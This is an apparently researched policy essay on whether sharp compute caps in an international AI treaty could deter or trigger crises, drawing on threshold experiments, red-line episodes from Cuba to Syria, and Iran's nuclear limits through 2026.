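Halfway through, some groups with an uncertain target unexpectedly received better information. Learning that the target was within 30% of $120 did not improve their chances, but groups that learned it was within 10% paid in significantly more over the remaining rounds than groups that received no warning, and their average chance of success was 61%. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 61% and 42% could be luck. Even with the better warning, only two of the ten groups reached $132 ($22 a player), the total that would have made them safe.

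Hurlstone and colleagues also describe two older experiments with a known target that bear on treaty design. One, by Tavoni and colleagues (2011), made the players unequal. In the first three rounds, the software forced half of each group to pay the maximum and the other half to pay nothing. When players could then choose for themselves, those who had kept their money still paid much less than the others, and groups often missed the target. When players could announce non-binding pledges, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, and far more groups reached it. This qualifies the lesson of the X and Y game, because it shows that unequal parties can coordinate if they can communicate.

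In the other experiment, Milinski, Röhl and Marotzke (2011) gave some groups an intermediate target to reach by the middle of the game. Payments rose towards the halfway mark, dropped sharply after it, and then rose again. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target than groups without an intermediate one. This mildly supports tiers below a compute cap, if tiers work as intermediate targets. However, the drop after the halfway mark suggests that people may relax once they have met one.

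### When nature does the punishing

In all the climate games, the loss was automatic. No student had to detect a shortfall, decide whether to punish it, pay for the punishment or wonder whether anyone else would join in. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the success of the groups with a known target to this automatic loss, writing that "Mother Nature" enforced cooperation. Where the target was uncertain or absent, players would have had to enforce cooperation themselves.

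A treaty cap is a convention, not a physical threshold. If states set a cap of 10^25 FLOP and a developer uses 1.01 × 10^25, the extra compute will probably just produce a slightly better model. The cap is therefore different from the danger threshold, the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Everyone can know the cap exactly because negotiators wrote it down, but nobody knows where the danger threshold lies, or whether there is a single one. The students cooperated when they knew the danger threshold, and making the cap more precise would not help states locate theirs.

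The uncertainty about compute is also far wider than any tested in Magdeburg, where cooperation failed once the target could be 7% above or below its expected value. The proposed caps alone range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Suppose everyone agreed that 10^25 FLOP was safe, and that the danger point was equally likely to lie anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 on a logarithmic scale. Increasing a run from 10^25 by 10% would then carry about a 2% chance of disaster. A government that valued the gain at more than 2% of its own losses in a disaster would go ahead, and it could reason in much the same way about the next 10%. Students faced a similar choice when the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, since withholding one chip raised the risk by only 1 percentage point.

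Someone who believes that the disaster would be human extinction can reasonably argue that a 2% chance is enough to justify restraint. In the chip game, a large enough loss makes restraint worthwhile even when the danger point is very uncertain. The 2012 experiment also found that uncertainty about the disaster's severity did not undermine cooperation. But everyone in the laboratory knew that missing the target would lead to some disaster, and governments have not agreed that AI poses such a danger. A government that doubts the danger exists has little reason to fear crossing even a clearly drawn line.

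Penalties could impose a loss for exceeding the cap, as nature does for crossing the danger point in the games. If a state could be sure of losing more than it gained by exceeding the cap, the cap would itself become a known danger point, and the first row of the chip table would be a better guide to what followed. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade to deter countries from ignoring it. They contrast it with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had a numerical target but no effective enforcement. The United States stayed out, and Canada had no incentive to comply or to remain a party. In this comparison, a clear number without a penalty achieved little. States would still have to impose the penalties, so negotiators would again face the problem of getting several states to respond together.

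A compute cap is also more fragile than the targets in the games. In the games, contributions are added together, so a generous student can make up for a selfish one. When the target was exactly 150, a third of the students said they chose their contribution mainly to be safe or to cover what others might fail to give. But if one developer trains a dangerous model, nobody can offset it by training a smaller one. A compute agreement therefore needs every capable party to comply, although there are far fewer such parties than sources of greenhouse gases.

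### Borders between states

National borders are a closer parallel in one respect, because they, like compute limits, are conventions that states must enforce. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, studied new international borders of the twentieth century, some of which followed older administrative lines, such as the edge of a province or a colony. States had fewer later disputes over these borders than over the others, and the disputes that did arise were less likely to become military confrontations.

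Schelling's theory would predict this, since an old line, like the 38th parallel, is already on everybody's maps. The finding also concerns real governments with a great deal at stake, unlike experiments on students.

Borders were not drawn at random, however. An old provincial boundary usually comes with roads, courts and police districts that fit it, and people have arranged their lives around it. These could keep the peace even if the line had no value as a focal point. States may also be more likely to adopt an existing boundary when they are on fairly good terms, while a new line may mark only where two armies stopped. The pattern is also only a tendency. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 across a border that followed the line between two Soviet republics.

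Compute has very little history of this kind. The thresholds in EU and Californian law come closest to an old administrative line, and neither has been in force for more than a few years. The border study gives negotiators some reason to use one of those thresholds instead of inventing their own, even though both trigger legal obligations rather than cap compute.

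## How can crossing a sharp line turn into a crisis?

If governments have to punish violations of a compute cap themselves, they also have to convince each other beforehand that they will. They usually do this by publicly promising to respond, but such a promise also makes it harder to overlook a minor or doubtful violation.

### How a public threat traps the state that makes it

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe a tactic called tying hands, in which a government deliberately makes breaking its word more damaging to itself. They discuss promises not to attack, but the same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a government would lose 4 units by punishing a violator, through lost trade and the risk of retaliation, but only 2 by tolerating the violation. It will tolerate the violation, and its rivals can work this out. Now suppose it publicly promises to respond,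 and would lose a further 3 in reputation if it broke that promise. It would then lose 5 by backing down but still only 4 by punishing, so its threat becomes believable.

A government that seems to back down loses the same amount of reputation whatever caused the crossing. Suppose a run exceeds the cap because of an engineer's mistake, and the government knows this and sees no harm in it. It would still lose 3 by seeming to back down, but it would lose 4 by punishing, so it lets the matter go. If an election or a nervous ally raises the loss from backing down to 5, the government will punish a crossing it knows is harmless.

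It is uncertain how much the political damage from backing down weighs on leaders. The political scientist Michael Tomz found in survey experiments that voters disapprove of leaders who make a threat and then back down. The historian Marc Trachtenberg looked for the same effect in past crises between great powers and found little sign of it.

On 4 September 1962, John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to place offensive missiles in Cuba. Soviet leaders had decided months earlier to send them, so the warning came too late to deter them. On 16 October, after a spy plane had photographed the missile sites, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care. But because he had said that it would not accept the missiles, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

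The accused state also has to decide what to do while it waits for the response. Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. A state that expects an attack on its data centres might copy the model to another site, put air defences around the cluster, or expel inspectors who could be helping to choose targets. Its rivals would see these steps as signs of guilt, even though an innocent state has reason to take them too.

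Crossing a sharp line might also push other governments to respond before they have checked the facts, because they know the run could keep growing while they wait. At 40% of rated speed, 100,000 H100s add about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week. If inspectors found such a run at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and governments took a week to agree on a response, the total could reach 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the time they acted.

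Kennedy had six days to consider his options before he told the public about the missiles, and during that time he moved away from an immediate air strike and towards a naval blockade. A compute agreement might not allow such a delay. States can respond together more easily if a joint inspectorate announces violations to everyone, but then legislators, journalists and voters will also hear about them and want to know what their government will do.

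Kennedy could also let one crossing pass because few people knew that he had drawn a line. His advisers had agreed on 23 October that if a missile battery in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, the United States would destroy the battery. Four days later, Soviet officers there shot one down without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot, but Kennedy did not retaliate.

### Syria in 2013

Sometimes a government draws a public line and then does not respond as expected when it is crossed. In August 2012, President Obama told reporters that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, describe this as a threat of retaliation against the Syrian government. By June 2013 the United States had concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale, and Obama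 responded by increasing military support for the rebels. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people.

Obama decided on air strikes. After Britain's parliament voted against joining them, he asked Congress for approval, which looked unlikely. Before Congress could vote, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons.

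Critics called this a humiliation, and Senator John McCain blamed Obama's foreign policy for Russia's seizure of Crimea the following year. Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies red lines, views it more favorably. He argues that a violator briefly fears retaliation after crossing a line, and that a government that acts quickly can trade restraint for concessions. Syria did hand over its declared stockpile without an American strike. But the trade was only a partial success, because Syria kept or rebuilt part of its arsenal and attacked with sarin again in 2017.

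So crossing a line does not automatically lead to war, even when a president has staked his reputation on a response. But Syria could not strike back at the United States, and Washington could take three weeks to change its mind without much danger to itself. A similar delay would be more dangerous in a confrontation between the United States and China over a training run, because each could strike back at the other.

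### Why a flat penalty can encourage large violations

A single line tends to lead to a single penalty, since every run above it is equally a violation. A single penalty weakens what economists call marginal deterrence, the power of a penalty to discourage someone who has already decided to break a rule from breaking it more seriously. As in the English proverb, a thief who would be hanged for stealing a lamb may as well steal a sheep.

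Suppose that each factor of ten above the cap is worth 3 to a violator, and that any crossing brings a flat penalty of 5. A run at ten times the cap gains 3, for a net loss of 2, while a run at a hundred times the cap gains 6, for a net gain of 1. The violator breaks even at about 46 times the cap. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a state that had decided to cheat would aim well above 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

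The penalty could instead rise with the size of the violation. The table compares the flat penalty with one of 4 for each factor of ten, and with a combination of the two.

| Size of run | Gain | Net result, flat penalty of 5 | Net result, 4 per factor of ten | Net result, 2 plus 4 per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | 0.12 | −4.88 | −0.04 | −2.04 |
| 10 times | 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
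| 100 times | 6 | +1 | −2 | −4 |
| 1,000 times | 9 | +4 | −3 | −5 |

A charge of 4 per factor removes the reason to go far over the limit, because each further step loses a developer more than it gains. But a developer that overshoots by 10% loses only 0.04, which is hardly enough to make it watch its total carefully. The charge also stops deterring violations if inspectors miss too many of them. If they catch seven in ten, the expected charge falls to 2.8 per factor, less than the gain of 3, and a developer can expect to gain from a violation of any size.

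Adding a fixed 2 to the charge helps with both problems. Even if inspectors miss three violations in ten, a run at a thousand times the cap still has an expected loss of 0.8. But an honest developer with a faulty meter also has to pay the extra 2.

The flat penalty looks even worse when a developer crosses the line by accident. A developer that has mistakenly gone 10% over and expects a penalty of 5 can't reduce it by stopping, and would gain 3 from each further factor of ten in compute. If the aim is to get the developer to shut the run down, the penalty has to be smaller for a developer that does.

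These numbers are only illustrative, and real penalties would seldom be completely flat. Governments would presumably react more strongly to a run at a thousand times the cap than to one just above it. But a violator has to predict that reaction, and a treaty that sets only one line gives it little basis for doing so.

### How states get round red lines

States often look for a way to gain what they want without clearly crossing the line. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between one state that tries to take things, mainly by fait accompli, and another that draws lines to stop it. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) illustrates the fait accompli with an armed criminal who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The criminal could shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to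 shoot unless he hands it over. In a fait accompli, the criminal just grabs the wallet and bets that the man will not fight to get it back.

Four weaknesses in a red line make this bet more attractive. A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes its two sides, so a small step across seems too trivial to fight over. It is imprecise if the parties can disagree about where it lies. It is incomplete if a state can reach the same end without crossing it. It is unverifiable if the state that drew it cannot tell, or cannot show others, that someone has crossed it.

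The Berlin blockade of 1948, one of Altman's two main cases, began with a gap of this kind. The Soviet Union had agreed in writing to let Western aircraft use three air corridors to the city, but no written agreement covered roads and railways. Each side tried to advance without being the first to shoot. The Soviets closed the ground routes and left the aircraft alone. The Western powers responded by flying in food and coal, which forced the Soviets to choose between shooting down the planes and letting the city survive.

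Altman also collected data on every case since 1918 in which a state seized a piece of another's territory by fait accompli. Two-thirds of these seizures were in grey areas, where the border was unclear or an island lay awkwardly between two countries. This fits the theory, although a count of seizures does not show how many other grey areas states left alone. Altman found that salami tactics were rare.

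A fait accompli usually succeeds without a war. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands between 1918 and 2018, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. No outside power fired a shot to defend a victim. But a state that seizes territory is betting that the other side will hold back, and Altman thought in 2018 that misjudging this was probably the most likely route to war with Russia or China.

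Publishing an exact compute cap would fix only some of these weaknesses. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is precise if the treaty also defines which operations count, but it is still arbitrary. It is incomplete if a developer can move the work to a country outside the agreement, and unverifiable if clusters can be hidden. Altman warns that a clear statement of policy is "no panacea". He prefers tripwires, such as the small Western garrison in Berlin, which an attacker could not avoid fighting. The nearest equivalent for compute might be foreign inspectors who work permanently at large clusters. Expelling them would be unmistakable, unlike a run 1% over the cap. Altman adds that installing a tripwire can also be a provocation.

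### A numerical line for Pakistan

Altman and Nicholas Miller, who studies nuclear proliferation, applied the theory to nuclear programmes. A state that wants to stop another from getting the bomb can forbid it to enrich uranium, assemble a weapon or conduct a test. Lines like these all have weak points. A government can assemble a weapon in secret. A ban on reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, leaves a government free to enrich uranium instead. Israel promised the United States that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, but its ambassador argued in 1968 that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced.

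The United States tried a numerical line with Pakistan. In 1982 President Reagan had warned General Zia, Pakistan's military ruler, that certain steps towards a bomb would endanger American aid. In 1984 officials wanted to add a 5% limit on uranium enrichment, which is enough for reactor fuel but not for a weapon. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) contains the records of their debate. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, while the Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact". Reagan's letter said that enrichment above 5% would have the same significance as the steps he had already discussed with Zia, but did not mention ending aid.

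Zia's reply ignored the 5% limit. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it would sell Pakistan 500 air-to-air missiles. By June 1986 Adelman was writing that Zia had "lied to us again" about the limit, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. American aid continued until 1990.

The number was clear, and a better one would have made little difference, because the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan more than it wanted to enforce the limit. The CIA also predicted that Zia would respond to an aid cut-off by working harder on the bomb. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) criticises American policy more generally for preferring tangible indicators to an understanding of what the other government wants.

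The greatest danger of war came from India, which had not drawn the line. In July 1984, American intelligence warned that India might soon attack Pakistan's nuclear facilities and that Pakistan would probably strike back, leading to full-scale war. A compute agreement could produce a similar problem if its members tolerated a violation that frightened a state outside it.

### Fear of a decisive AI advantage

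Crossing the line would be more dangerous if governments believed that advanced AI could permanently settle the balance of power in one state's favor, which writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that this belief gives states a reason to go to war to keep a rival from gaining that advantage. They think war is particularly plausible if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination.

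Such a promise is hard to make credible. Patell and Guest point out that a government with overwhelming power would have little to fear from breaking its word, and that its intentions might change once domination became possible. A rival that doubts the promise may prefer to act while it still can.

There are also good reasons to expect restraint. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might fail to destroy a rival's AI programme, and that both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think preventive action would become more likely if a rival's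 AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A compute cap could weaken one of these reasons for restraint, because a large training run would no longer look harmless once both governments had agreed that it was too dangerous to allow. Suppose a government is certain that an attack on a rival's data centres would succeed, and rates the harm to itself at 20 from attacking and 100 from being dominated by the rival. It has a reason to attack if it puts the chance of domination above 20%. The government might put that chance at 5% while the rival keeps to the cap. A run 10% over the cap adds very little to the rival's power, but the government may take it as a sign that the rival has decided to race, and raise its estimate to 25%.

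In this example the danger comes mostly from what the crossing suggests about the rival's intentions, so even partial reassurance could prevent an attack. If the rival opened the data centre and stopped the run, and the estimate fell from 25% to 15%, the government would no longer have a reason to attack. Patell and Guest argue more generally that restraint requires only enough confidence to keep adversaries below the point at which they would fight.

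Rumours of a crossing could do as much damage as a real one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the belief that a rival is months from a breakthrough could destabilise relations between states. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win a war. Governments can at least count compute. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* expects more openness to lower the risk on balance, but warns that it could backfire when a country learns more about its rival's progress.

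No state has yet attacked another to stop it from developing advanced AI, and researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place the proponents of deterrence by sabotage at the high end. At the low end they place the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, whose *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that would push states towards an attack. These works are about AGI or superintelligence, and none examines what would happen if a country exceeded an agreed compute cap. A training run slightly over 10^25 FLOP would probably frighten governments much less than those systems would.

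### Is the line or the response to blame?

A reasonable objection is that the threatened response causes the crisis and the line itself is harmless. Developers can pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without alarming anyone because crossing it only adds legal duties. If the agreed response to a crossing were a request for an explanation, few crossings would become crises, however sharp the line.

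This is largely right, but a sharp line can still contribute to a crisis. If any breach of a 10^25 FLOP cap triggers a severe response, the 2% difference between runs of 0.99 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP can determine whether there is a confrontation.

Leaving the limit vague can cause crises too. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war. In July 1990 the American ambassador to Iraq told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait, and Iraq invaded Kuwait eight days later. Historians still argue about how much either statement influenced the decision to invade, but both attackers met a far stronger response than the United States had led them to expect. A vague limit is also harder to maintain as the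 danger gets closer. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) observes that American presidents could avoid defining what would trigger the use of force only while Iran was many months or years from having enough material for a bomb.

Altman counted eleven red lines in the Cuban missile crisis and found that those who drew them often made clear demands but were vague about the consequences. The NATO treaty similarly obliges all members to help if one suffers an armed attack, but lets each decide what action it considers necessary. NATO's members can make up for this vagueness by planning together in private. The United States and China could hardly do the same under a compute agreement, since each would be the state the other most wanted to deter.

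A government that can choose how to respond to a breach can treat an engineer's mistake as a mistake. But it still needs good measurements, and time to check them, to know whether the breach was a mistake.

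## What happened when states neared or crossed numerical limits on weapons?

States have set numerical limits on weapons for about a century, and they have often had to decide how to respond when a rival neared or exceeded one. Iran's nuclear programme is the most useful example for compute because it was subject to both sharp and graduated limits. In 2012 Israel drew a single line and hinted at war if Iran crossed it. In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed on a set of limits, with inspectors to check them and a procedure for settling disputes. In a simpler case from the Cold War, the United States deliberately exceeded a ceiling in SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, in November 1986, and no crisis followed.

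### What limits on uranium measure

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms, usually in centrifuges. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and suppose a plant keeps all 7. It has to remove 800 of the others to reach 3.5%, which is enough for a power reactor. Removing another 165 brings the share to 20%, another 23 to about 60%, and another 4 to about 90%, the usual level for weapons. A country that has enriched uranium for reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

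A country can also stop just short of a bomb. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define a nuclear threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Such a state has reached this position on purpose, whereas a state with nuclear latency has built up similar technology for other reasons and has no plan for a weapon. They describe the threshold as a zone, and a state may stay in it for a long time. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but seems to have waited roughly two decades before deciding to build and deploy weapons.

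A usable weapon also needs a warhead design, a missile or aircraft to carry it, and forces trained to operate it. But governments tend to judge a country's progress by its enriched uranium or plutonium, because these are hard to make and relatively easy to observe and count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has no mandate to look for the other parts of a weapons programme. Levite and Dalton warn that the measure can be very misleading, since a country with plenty of uranium may still need much more time to build a warhead that a missile can carry.

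### Israel's line of 2012

In September 2012, Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations. The line stood for one bomb's worth of nearly 20% enriched uranium, which he expected Iran to have by the following spring or summer. He did not give a weight, but analysts put the amount at about 240 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin.

Iran did not reach the line. IAEA inspectors reported a stock of 91 kg in August 2012, 167 kg in February 2013 and 196 kg in November 2013, the highest figure they recorded. By then Iran had produced more than 400 kg in total, but it had converted much of this into an oxide for reactor fuel, which did not count towards the line. Singh had pointed out in October 2012 that Iran could control the pace of the confrontation by raising or lowering its production in this way.

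The figures fit the theory that the threat worked, but they do not prove it. Iran had sent about half of its output for conversion before Netanyahu spoke, and it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Sanctions were also damaging its economy. At most, the record supports the conclusion that Iran knew roughly where the line was, had an easy way to stay below it, and did so.

Meanwhile, Iran made progress in areas the line did not cover. In 2013 it installed about a thousand centrifuges of a more efficient type. Lebovic notes that Iran's total number of centrifuges had grown from a couple of hundred to almost 20,000 in a dozen years. He argues that this capacity was at least as great a threat as the stock of 20% uranium, since it could eventually supply a large arsenal.

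The United States had set its own line much closer to a bomb. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, studied the public statements of Obama administration officials and found that the line was acquiring a nuclear weapon, though they never defined what counted as acquiring one. Two intelligence chiefs said that enrichment to 90% would be a good indicator. Tandler inferred that Washington would probably tolerate any lower level of enrichment, and worried that Iran could move by small steps to the verge of a bomb.

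Neither government had to enforce its line at the time. Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president in August 2013 and reached an interim agreement with the six powers that November. By July 2014 Iran had diluted or converted its whole stock of uranium gas enriched to 20%.

### The 2015 deal and two small excesses

The full agreement followed in July 2015 and took effect in January 2016. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it as hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms. It had held about 10,000 kg, according to Lebovic. Iran also had to cut its centrifuges from around 19,000 to about 6,000. The agreement separately limited Iran to 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country make plutonium.

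Iran twice exceeded the 130-tonne heavy-water limit in the first year. In February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, 0.7% over the limit. Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad within about a week. The United States later agreed to buy 32 tonnes for $8.6 million, which helped Iran stay below the limit. On 8 November, the day Americans elected Donald Trump, inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes. Iran sent 11 tonnes to Oman, which ended the matter.

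The wording of the limit was open to dispute. The text called 130 tonnes an estimate of Iran's needs and required Iran to offer anything beyond that for export, so Iran could say it had not broken a strict cap. The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, treated the figure as a limit and told Iran to avoid such excesses. But Iran could correct the excess whether it had been careless or was testing the other parties, so nobody had to prove which.

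The parties also had a committee, the Joint Commission, to decide what counted toward the limit. In January 2017 it agreed to disregard some low-enriched uranium stuck in the pipes of a processing plant because it judged that Iran could not recover it. This greatly reduced Iran's official stock without any uranium leaving the country. Critics could reasonably call this bending the rules, but it also kept a technical question from leading to an accusation.

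These episodes are the best evidence in the Iranian case that a sharp numerical limit need not produce a crisis. Iran and the United States both wanted the deal to survive, a small excess of heavy water brought Iran no closer to a bomb in the short run, and other countries were willing to take the surplus. The episodes provide little evidence of how the same parties would have handled a large or secret excess.

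### The announced breaches

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran stayed within them for more than a year after the withdrawal. In May 2019, Rouhani announced that Iran would start to abandon the limits in stages, 60 days apart, unless the remaining parties restored the economic benefits it had lost.

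| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg limit, then enriched to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and exceeded 130 tonnes of heavy water |
| January 2020 | Said that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Resumed enrichment to 20% |
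| April 2021 | Began enrichment to 60% |

At the first breach, inspectors found 205 kg of uranium, about 1% more than the 202.8 kg contained in the permitted 300 kg of gas. In relative terms, this was hardly larger than the heavy-water excess of February 2016. Other governments treated it far more seriously because Iran had announced it as a deliberate step and promised to go further, which they could not have learned from the inspectors' measurement alone.

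The limits themselves are hard to blame for the breakdown. The numbers and the inspectors were the same in 2017 and July 2019, but by July 2019 Iran had lost most of what it had received for complying. The United States had also removed the simplest way to correct an excess. In May 2019 it ended the sanctions exemptions for swapping Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium and for storing its heavy water in Oman.

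Outside events pushed Iran to enrich uranium to higher levels at least twice. Its parliament ordered a return to 20% enrichment after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020. The move to 60% came days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for both. Iran's leaders may have wanted to reach those levels anyway, but the timing does not suggest that they were simply exploiting a gap in the rules.

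The other parties had no penalty proportionate to breaches of this size. The only penalty the deal provided at the United Nations was the return of all the old sanctions together, which would almost certainly have ended the deal. Britain, France and Germany opened a formal dispute in January 2020 but let it continue without a deadline. The United States tried to bring the sanctions back later that year, but 13 of the other 14 members of the Security Council rejected the attempt, mostly because the United States had left the deal.

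Iran could raise the pressure gradually, while its opponents had to choose between protest and a response that most of them considered too severe. By June 2025, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was more than 45 times the limit.

### War and its aftermath

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its inspection obligations. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

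Iran had passed the 300 kg limit almost six years before Israel attacked and had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years, so a newly crossed limit does not explain the timing of the attack. American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, though Israel said that it was moving towards one. Iran's uranium stock was part of the case for war, because it would have let Iran move quickly towards a bomb. But Israel also had an opportunity that it might not have had later, because its strikes in 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences and the 60-day period that Trump had set for negotiations had just run out.

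The UN sanctions, the deal's main formal penalty, returned only after the war, when Israel and the United States had already used force. This was more than six years after the first breach. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August, and the sanctions took effect again on 28 September (GMT). Russia and China rejected the move.

The attack damaged the centrifuges and also left inspectors with less evidence about Iran's uranium. The Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) that inspectors have been unable since June 2025 to verify a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, material they would normally check every month. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg for a first bomb. The IAEA also does not know exactly where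 the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

Lebovic warned in 2016 that an attack would give Iran less reason to admit inspectors, who might help an enemy choose its next targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and stressed that the IAEA's work had to stay confidential. Iran may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, but after the February attack it is plausible that it fears inspections would help an enemy choose targets.

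In June 2026, Iran and the United States agreed on a preliminary deal that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions and open strait as nuclear talks continue*, 2026). The deal gave them 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement (Today.az, *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival*, 2026), but they did not reach one. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto its actions.

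Iran was still studying proposals from Qatari and Pakistani mediators in late November, according to EconoTimes (*Iran Weighs Proposals as Qatar, Pakistan Mediate With U.S.*, 2026). One proposal may be to cap enrichment at 3.67% again, but that report deserves caution because it comes from anonymous sources via the broadcaster Al Arabiya and the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026). If it is right, negotiators are still drawn to the old limit even though the agreement that set it has collapsed, much as Schelling would have expected.

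### Did the red lines help?

Events from 2012 to 2014 partly support Singh's view that red lines prevent conflict. Iran stayed below Israel's line, Israel did not launch a military strike, and negotiators had time to reach an interim agreement. But Iran also elected a new president and faced severe sanctions during this period, and either might have led to talks without Netanyahu's red line.

Lebovic argues that a rival's intentions matter more than anything governments can count. He points out that Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran, yet nobody threatens to bomb them. Events after 2018 fit this view well, since Iran changed its behaviour when its incentives changed. The view is less helpful to negotiators, because inspectors cannot measure intentions the way they can weigh uranium, and rival governments will usually disagree about them. Limits can at least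 provide evidence of intentions, as they did when Iran kept complying after the American withdrawal.

The political scientists Hymans and Gratias object to where Israel drew its line. In their view, Netanyahu treated having enough uranium for a bomb as practically the same as having one. They think Iran is very unlikely to build an arsenal without testing a weapon first, so they consider Obama's line, which was an actual weapon, easier to defend. A nuclear explosion would be hard to mistake for an accident or a measurement error.

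However, a line that late leaves little time to act. Lebovic thinks the best objection to it is that Iran could hide a large amount of enriched uranium before testing anything. The present uncertainty over 440.9 kg of near-weapons-grade material makes that objection look stronger, although Iran has not tested a weapon, and an attack rather than a late red line interrupted the inspections. Compute negotiators would face the same choice between an early line that catches harmless activity and a late one that may not leave enough time to respond.

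### SALT II in 1986

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979. One of its limits allowed each side a combined total of 1,320 bombers with long-range cruise missiles and launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments said they would respect it as long as the other did.

On 27 May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits. He accused the Soviet Union of several violations, including deploying a forbidden type of missile. On 28 November the US Air Force put its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles into service, bringing the American total to 1,321. The Soviet government condemned the decision and said a week later that it would keep to the limits for the time being.

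The Soviet Union probably waited because more American bombers would not have changed the outcome of a war. Each side had around 10,000 long-range warheads and could destroy the other whatever the other did first, so the Soviet Union lost little by waiting. The excess was less than 0.1%, but its size cannot fully explain the Soviet decision, because the United States had abandoned the limit altogether and planned to equip more bombers.

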